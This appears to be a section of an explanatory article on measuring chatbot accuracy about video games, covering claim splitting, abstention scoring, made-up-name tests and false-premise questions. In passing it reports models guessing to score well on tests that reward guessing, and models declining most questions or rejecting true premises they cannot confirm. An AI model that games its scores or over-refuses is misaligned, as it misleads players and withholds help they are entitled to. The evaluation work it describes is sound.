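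A model can be highly accurate on single claims and still make errors in many of its full answers. If 95% of its claims are true and its errors are independent, about 66% of its eight-claim answers will be free of errors (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Errors probably cluster in answers about subjects on which the model is less accurate, which would raise that share. An evaluator should therefore count the full answers that contain an error instead of calculating the number from a short-question score.

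Padding makes the average even less informative. Suppose the chatbot adds eight easy true claims to the Fortress answer, for example that StarCraft II is a strategy game and that Blizzard made it. Precision rises to 14/16, or 0.88, and F1@10 rises from 0.67 to 0.93 because the 14 supported claims exceed the ten required. The added claims don't help the player detect cloaked units. If recall were instead measured against the ten facts on the evaluator's list, it would stay at 0.6, and the F1 score would rise only to 0.71.

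Models do write like this, as in LLMpedia's *Pokémon*, an article by GPT-5-mini that names eight of the series' regions in one sentence about gameplay. Splitting that sentence could yield eight easy claims, none of which would help a player who is stuck. Dropping claims that don't bear on the question prevents most of this, but the evaluator should still check the dropped claims separately, because a false aside can mislead a player.

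### Mistakes in the splitting

The score also depends on how the evaluator, or more often a language model, splits the answer into claims. The last claim about the Fortress could become two, that the Fortress can use Scanner Sweep and that Scanner Sweep reveals cloaked units. The second is true, so precision would rise from 6/8 to 7/9 even though the answer hasn't changed.

Losing a condition is more serious. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that Vipers can't abduct Siege Tanks in siege mode under patch 5.0.15. If the splitter leaves out "in siege mode", the checker will rightly mark the shortened claim false, and the chatbot will lose credit for the splitter's mistake.

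Liu and colleagues had four people examine 451 facts that SAFE's splitter had extracted from answers by two models. About 13% were incomplete, and half of those had lost a condition. The splitter also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer, typically statements that one thing causes or comes before another. Strategy advice is full of such statements, so the splitter may miss more facts in game guides than in biographies.

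The researchers' own method, VeriFact, uses three language models to look for incomplete and missing facts, then rewrites the incomplete ones and adds the missing ones. It produced 19% fewer incomplete facts than the best alternative. Imperfect rewriting can still help, but for game answers somebody should compare a sample of the claims with the original text, particularly those the checker marked false.

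*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) argues that the claims a splitter produces must be good in themselves and also suit the model that will check them. *EAVer* (2026) groups related claims and reuses the evidence it finds, while older methods search again for each claim. It searches only when its confidence in a claim is too low for a direct verdict. Skipping searches saves money, but it is risky for games because models can be confident about values that a patch has changed. It also saves little when claims are checked against a local table, where lookups cost almost nothing.

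*EAVer* separately scores how well the splitter divides answers into claims, using an F1 score that falls if it misses claims or produces too many. An evaluator could do the same with a few dozen game answers that people have split by hand.

### Claims that the source doesn't mention

"Not found" can mean that a claim is false or that the source is incomplete. In the Fortress example, if a complete table of the game's upgrades didn't list Bastion Plating under that or any other name, that would show it doesn't exist. Its absence from a wiki page wouldn't, because the page might not cover every upgrade.

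How an evaluator counts these claims can change the score a lot. FActScore counts them as unsupported, so the Fortress answer scores 75%. Saeed and Razniewski leave them out of precision, which would give 6/7, or 86%. The clearest solution is to publish all three counts (here six supported, one contradicted and one not found).

Their LLMpedia project shows how much the source matters. They had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with one on the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links the models put in each article. A judge model extracted up to ten claims from each article in a sample and compared them with Wikipedia or other websites. In a random sample of 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini, 567 had subjects with a Wikipedia page. On average, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims in those articles, contradicted 1.2%, and had too little evidence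 to judge the other 30.5%.

*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a later paper about the project's website, gives the example of an article on a yearly linguistics conference. Wikipedia supported four of the article's ten claims and didn't settle the other six. When the judge used other websites instead, five of those six were supported.

They conclude that the model's main failure is "silence, not error". The 1.2% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The judge is instructed not to mark a claim false just because the source doesn't mention it, so most invented claims would be counted as unsettled. A person who checked 33 of the judge's "supported" verdicts disagreed with four. If one of those four claims was false, and the judge missed false claims at the same rate across the sample, the 1.2% would rise by about two percentage points.

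They also contrast the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. This comparison doesn't show that short questions overestimate accuracy in long answers, because the two figures cover different facts and an unsettled claim may still be true.

LLMpedia doesn't provide an accuracy figure for video games. Its topic-focused runs cover Ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, quantum physics and the manga *One Piece*. It includes an article on *Pokémon* but no verdicts on that article's claims.

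The same method would also work badly for obscure games. The project's list of 133 trusted websites contains no game wikis, and most unlisted sites score too low for the judge to read their full pages. The judge would probably label true claims about Pokémon Prism that appear only on a fan wiki as unsettled, and do the same for made-up claims.

### A comparison for games

No published study seems to have compared short and long answers about the same game facts. HalluLens (Bang et al.) has separate tasks for short and long answers, but both use Wikipedia.

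An evaluator could run the comparison with facts from a game's data files. They would first ask a short question, such as whether the Planetary Fortress can use Scanner Sweep. They would then ask for that fact together with four others, in random order so that a fact's position isn't confused with its difficulty. Finally, they would ask how to protect a distant base from cloaked units, without naming any buildings. They would ask each question in a separate conversation, with the same model settings and game version.

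The first two questions would show how often a model gives a fact correctly on its own but gets it wrong in a longer answer. For the third, the evaluator would check every claim and whether the plan could work. Repeating this for a famous game and an obscure one would show whether short-question scores predict errors equally well for both. The evaluator should also repeat each short question, since answers can vary between attempts.

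Until someone does this, short questions are the better choice for measuring which game facts a model can recall. To estimate how often players get bad advice, an evaluator has to grade full answers too. A few hundred answers to real players' questions would be enough. With 400 answers, the 95% confidence interval would be about plus or minus five percentage points.

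## How to count "I don't know" and questions about things that do not exist

A wrong answer from a chatbot can be worse for a player than "I don't know", because the player may spend an evening acting on it instead of looking elsewhere. Strict accuracy scores both replies as zero. An evaluator who wants to penalize wrong answers more than abstentions has to count abstentions separately and decide how much larger the penalty should be.

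### Three rates

Suppose two models get the same 100 questions about an obscure game. Model A answers all of them, 29 correctly and 71 wrongly. Model B answers 20 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 70.

*Accuracy* is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The *error rate among attempted answers* is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of right and wrong answers. The *abstention rate* is the share of all questions that the model declines to answer.

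| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 29% | 20% |
| Error rate among attempted answers | 71% | 33% |
| Abstention rate | 0% | 70% |

Many tests also publish a "hallucination rate", but they calculate it in different ways. HalluLens, by Bang and colleagues, divides the wrong answers by the attempted ones, which gives Model B 33%. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of professional and academic knowledge, divides them by all the answers that weren't fully right, including abstentions, which gives Model B 12.5% and Model A 100%. Others divide by all the questions, which gives Model B 10%. A reader can't compare two such rates without checking the denominators.

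The evaluator also needs a rule for answers such as "I'm not sure, but I think it's Larvitar". Counting this as an attempt makes sense, because the player will probably go looking for a Larvitar.

### What a wrong answer should cost

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose choosing a confidence threshold *t* and stating it in the prompt. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*t*/(1 − *t*). If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

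*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so answering pays only when the model's chance of being right exceeds the threshold. Here are the totals for the two models:

| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −42 | +10 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −184 | −10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −610 | −70 |

(Kalai and colleagues print the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3, the value that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses.)

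Model A scores higher than Model B only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.15 points. But at a threshold of 0.75, Model B scores lower than a model that declines every question, because a third of Model B's answers are wrong and the break-even rate at that threshold is a quarter.

The same rule can be written with different point values. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one. At *t* = 0.5, the totals become −21 and +5. Another version has no penalties and gives *t* points for "I don't know". All three versions rank models identically.

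The right threshold for players depends on how else they could find the answer. Suppose a right answer saves a player one minute of searching a wiki, while a wrong one wastes ten minutes of wandering. The penalty is then 10, and the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. For a ROM hack without a wiki, a right answer might save an hour. Ten wasted minutes are a sixth of that, so the penalty falls to 1/6 and the threshold to 1/7, or 14%. A doubtful guess is then worth having, as long as the chatbot labels it as a guess.

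No single threshold suits every player, so evaluators should publish the numbers of right, wrong and declined answers so that anyone can calculate the score they want. Ashok and colleagues had no separate grade for abstentions. GPT-5.6-sol got 29 answers right about Pokémon Prism, but at a threshold of 0.5 its total could be anywhere from −42 to +29, depending on how many of its other responses were wrong rather than declined.

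### The incentive to guess

If a test counts only right answers, "I don't know" always scores zero, while even a wild guess might score 1, so guessing is never the worse choice. Kalai and colleagues argue that this is one reason models still make things up, because developers tune them to do well on such tests. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They don't think adding a few specialised tests will help much while the main ones still reward guessing.

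OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a shorter article on the same research, compares two of the company's models on short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a threshold of 0.5, the scores per 100 questions would be −51 for o4-mini and −4 for the newer model. The comparison shows that accuracy alone can hide a large difference in wrong answers, but it can't establish that accuracy-based tests caused o4-mini to guess.

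Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the prompt may not make a model abstain more. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models barely changed how often they abstained as the stated penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their own confidence to decide. They would often have scored higher if they had acted on the confidence they stated. A developer could therefore have a program read that confidence and withhold answers that fall below a threshold based on the penalty.

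Players don't type scoring rules into a chatbot, so an evaluator who wants to measure the answers players get should leave the rule out of the prompt and apply the penalty when scoring. A second run with the rule in the prompt would show whether the model can follow it.

### Models that decline too much

One objection to Kalai and colleagues is that a chatbot can avoid every error by never answering, which makes it useless to a player. Scoring that penalizes wrong answers can still rank such a chatbot highly. AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and in 2025 a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 37, because only three of the 36 real models scored above zero.

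The best models have since done much better. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version of the test from October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. None of the test's 42 topics is video games, and these scores may not carry over to questions about obscure games.

Fable 5.2 nevertheless has a "hallucination rate" of about 57% by the test's definition, because 12 of the 21 points it lost were for wrong answers. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, the third lowest. In September, the lowest rate on the test's previous version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, was 1%, for a model with about a billion parameters. Models that small can't know much, and their low rates mean that they decline to answer most of what they don't know. Declining is good behaviour, but a player would get far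 more help from Fable 5.2.

A hobbyist quiz about VTubers (online entertainers who appear as animated characters) has a similar problem. In *I Built a Benchmark to Catch AI Lying*, the blogger davidca6 announces a rule of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, but the published "relative score" works out as right minus wrong, divided by right plus wrong. This formula ignores abstentions, so a model that answered one question correctly and declined the rest would score 100%. GPT-5 Mini, with 45% right and 8% wrong, came second with a relative score of 70%, while GLM-5.1, with 81% right, came fourth with 63%. Under the announced rule, GLM-5.1 would have beaten GPT-5 Mini by 63 points to 37. The post doesn't give the number of questions or explain how the answers were graded, so it is weak evidence about the models.

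### Testing with made-up names

Ordinary quizzes rarely test whether a model will describe something that doesn't exist. An evaluator can test this directly by asking about made-up items, units and buildings. These questions need no reference answers, because any description of a made-up thing is wrong.

Made-up names have to sound real. For example, combining the names of two StarCraft II buildings, the Sensor Tower and the Engineering Bay, gives "Engineering Tower". The evaluator then has to search the data of every version and mode, earlier games in the series, and popular mods to confirm that no such thing exists. An evaluator who checked only the official Pokémon games would wrongly conclude that the Wood type is made up, although it exists in the fan-made Pokémon Brown. A web search is also useful because fans may already have used the name in a hoax. The evaluator should repeat these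 checks after every patch, since a patch can add something with that name.

*PhantomBench* shows how to make up names and terms on a large scale. A program recombined parts of real names and technical terms, then discarded any result that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents, which left 62,411. A later web search for a subset of these suggested that 4.6% of the subset existed after all. Checking whether something exists is easier for games, since their files contain complete lists of what is in them.

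Next, the evaluator mixes the made-up names with real but obscure ones and asks about both in the same words. Without the real names, a model that denied the existence of everything would get a perfect score. The marks could work like this:

| Chatbot's reply | If the name is made up | If the name is real |
|---|---|---|
| Describes it | Accepted fake | Right or wrong, depending on the description |
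| "I don't know that one." | Correct caution | Abstention |
| "That isn't in the game." | Right | Rejected real item |

Saying that a real item does not exist is worse than answering "I don't know", because the player may stop looking for it. A fourth kind of reply, the silent substitution, is harder to notice. If a player asks about the Engineering Tower, which does not exist, a chatbot may describe the Engineering Bay without mentioning the switch. The evaluator should count these replies separately.

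The wording of a question greatly affects how often a model treats a made-up term as real. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest models in *PhantomBench*, did so 6% of the time when asked whether the terms existed, but 42% of the time when asked what they meant. A player would ask "What does the Engineering Tower do?", so the test should use questions like that.

Larger models weren't always safer. When asked what made-up terms meant, Llama 3.3 70B explained 51% of them, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B explained 26%. The researchers also checked 64 replies that counted as abstentions and found that 17% contained false information about something related.

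Across models and kinds of question, abstention rates on made-up names correlated at 0.78 with those on rare real names, but at only 0.31 with those on common real names. Testing a model with made-up names may therefore also indicate how it handles obscure games, for which reference answers are hard to get.

### HalluLens

Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 on both sides of the problem. For the made-up names, they mixed words from real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, and had language models invent businesses, events and products. For the real questions, they used facts from Wikipedia, which the models had almost certainly seen in training. The table shows five of the models. The share of wrong answers follows from the published rates:

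| Model | Made-up names accepted | Real questions declined | Real questions right | Real questions wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.9% | 56.7% | 19.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% | 17.3% | 74.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B rarely accepted made-up names, but it also declined five out of six real questions. Claude 3 Sonnet declined nearly the same number of real questions as Llama 3.1 405B but accepted five times as many made-up names, so a model that declines many questions doesn't necessarily decline the right ones.

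The choice between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B depends on the penalty. On the real questions, GPT-4o scores higher if the threshold is below about 40%, and Llama scores higher if it is above that.

The type of name also made a big difference. GPT-4o accepted 66% of the mixed names but only 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. Names built from real game terms probably resemble the mixed names more closely, so evaluators should expect models to accept them often.

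### When the chatbot can search

Search often helps with made-up names, because the chatbot finds nothing and declines. But a chatbot can also fill a gap in its documents from memory. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial systems on the same 1,000 documents and 1,000 questions, 18 of which the documents couldn't answer. Each system received each question three times. Google's system answered those 18 questions in 98% of the attempts, OpenAI's in 22% and CustomGPT.ai's in 17%. The authors work for CustomGPT.ai, but they published the full records, and they instructed only Google's and OpenAI's systems to decline.

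They counted every one of these answers as a violation, even the true ones, which made up 33 of the 53 from Google's system. A test for players should give credit for true answers. Deliberately leaving a few pages out of a game wiki would still be a good way to measure how often a chatbot fills gaps with false answers.

### False-premise questions

A made-up name is one kind of false premise. Another gives a real building an ability that belongs to a different one, which tests for misattribution. A program can write such questions from the game's tables by pairing a building with an ability missing from its row. Each should have a partner with a true premise:

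| Question about StarCraft II | Premise | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| How much energy does the Orbital Command's Scanner Sweep cost? | True | 50 |
| How much energy does the Planetary Fortress's Scanner Sweep cost? | False | It doesn't have Scanner Sweep |
| How do I salvage a Sensor Tower? | True since patch 5.0.14 | Depends on the version |

The evaluator should also vary how strongly the question assumes the false claim. "Can the Planetary Fortress use Scanner Sweep?" is neutral, while "Write a guide to using the Planetary Fortress's Scanner Sweep" assumes it can. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) used five levels. With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-OSS 20B correctly handled 79% of false claims at the weakest level and 30% at the strongest. Qwen 3 8B's rate fell from 80% to 55%.

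Models can do badly on false-premise questions even if they don't usually make things up. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small model that runs on the user's device. It made up answers to 69% of 110 false-premise questions, but declined to answer only 0.7% of 150 ordinary ones.

Players also can't tell from the style of an answer that their question had a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) found that models answered real Reddit questions with false premises as fluently as sound ones. Asking the model to check the premise helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average rating of 0.93 and questions with false premises an average of 0.84.

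Telling a chatbot to look harder for false premises can make it reject true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that caught more false premises mostly also rejected more true ones. Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, rejected 94% of the false premises in one set of questions but accepted only 76% of the true ones. On questions about cancer, it rejected 96% of the false premises and accepted 31% of the true ones. The models tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm, which would be a serious fault with obscure games, where one fan wiki may be the only source.

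The mix of questions can therefore decide which model looks better. Wang and colleagues read 100 questions that people had put to chatbots and found false premises in about 13. (With a sample that small, the true share could be anywhere from 8% to 21%, and it may be different for games.) Here is a constructed example with 50 made-up names and 50 real ones:

| | Fakes accepted | Real items rejected | Errors in the test | Expected errors per 100 questions if 13% concern fakes |
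|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 1 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 16 | 26 |
| Model D | 20 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 22 | 9 |

Model C scores better on the test, but Model D would make about a third as many errors with the more realistic mix. With that mix, Model C would be the better choice only if accepting a fake did at least 4.6 times as much harm as rejecting a real item. The last column probably exaggerates the difference, because the real names in such a test are deliberately obscure and models should reject fewer common names. Evaluators should report the two error rates separately so readers can apply them to the questions their own players ask.
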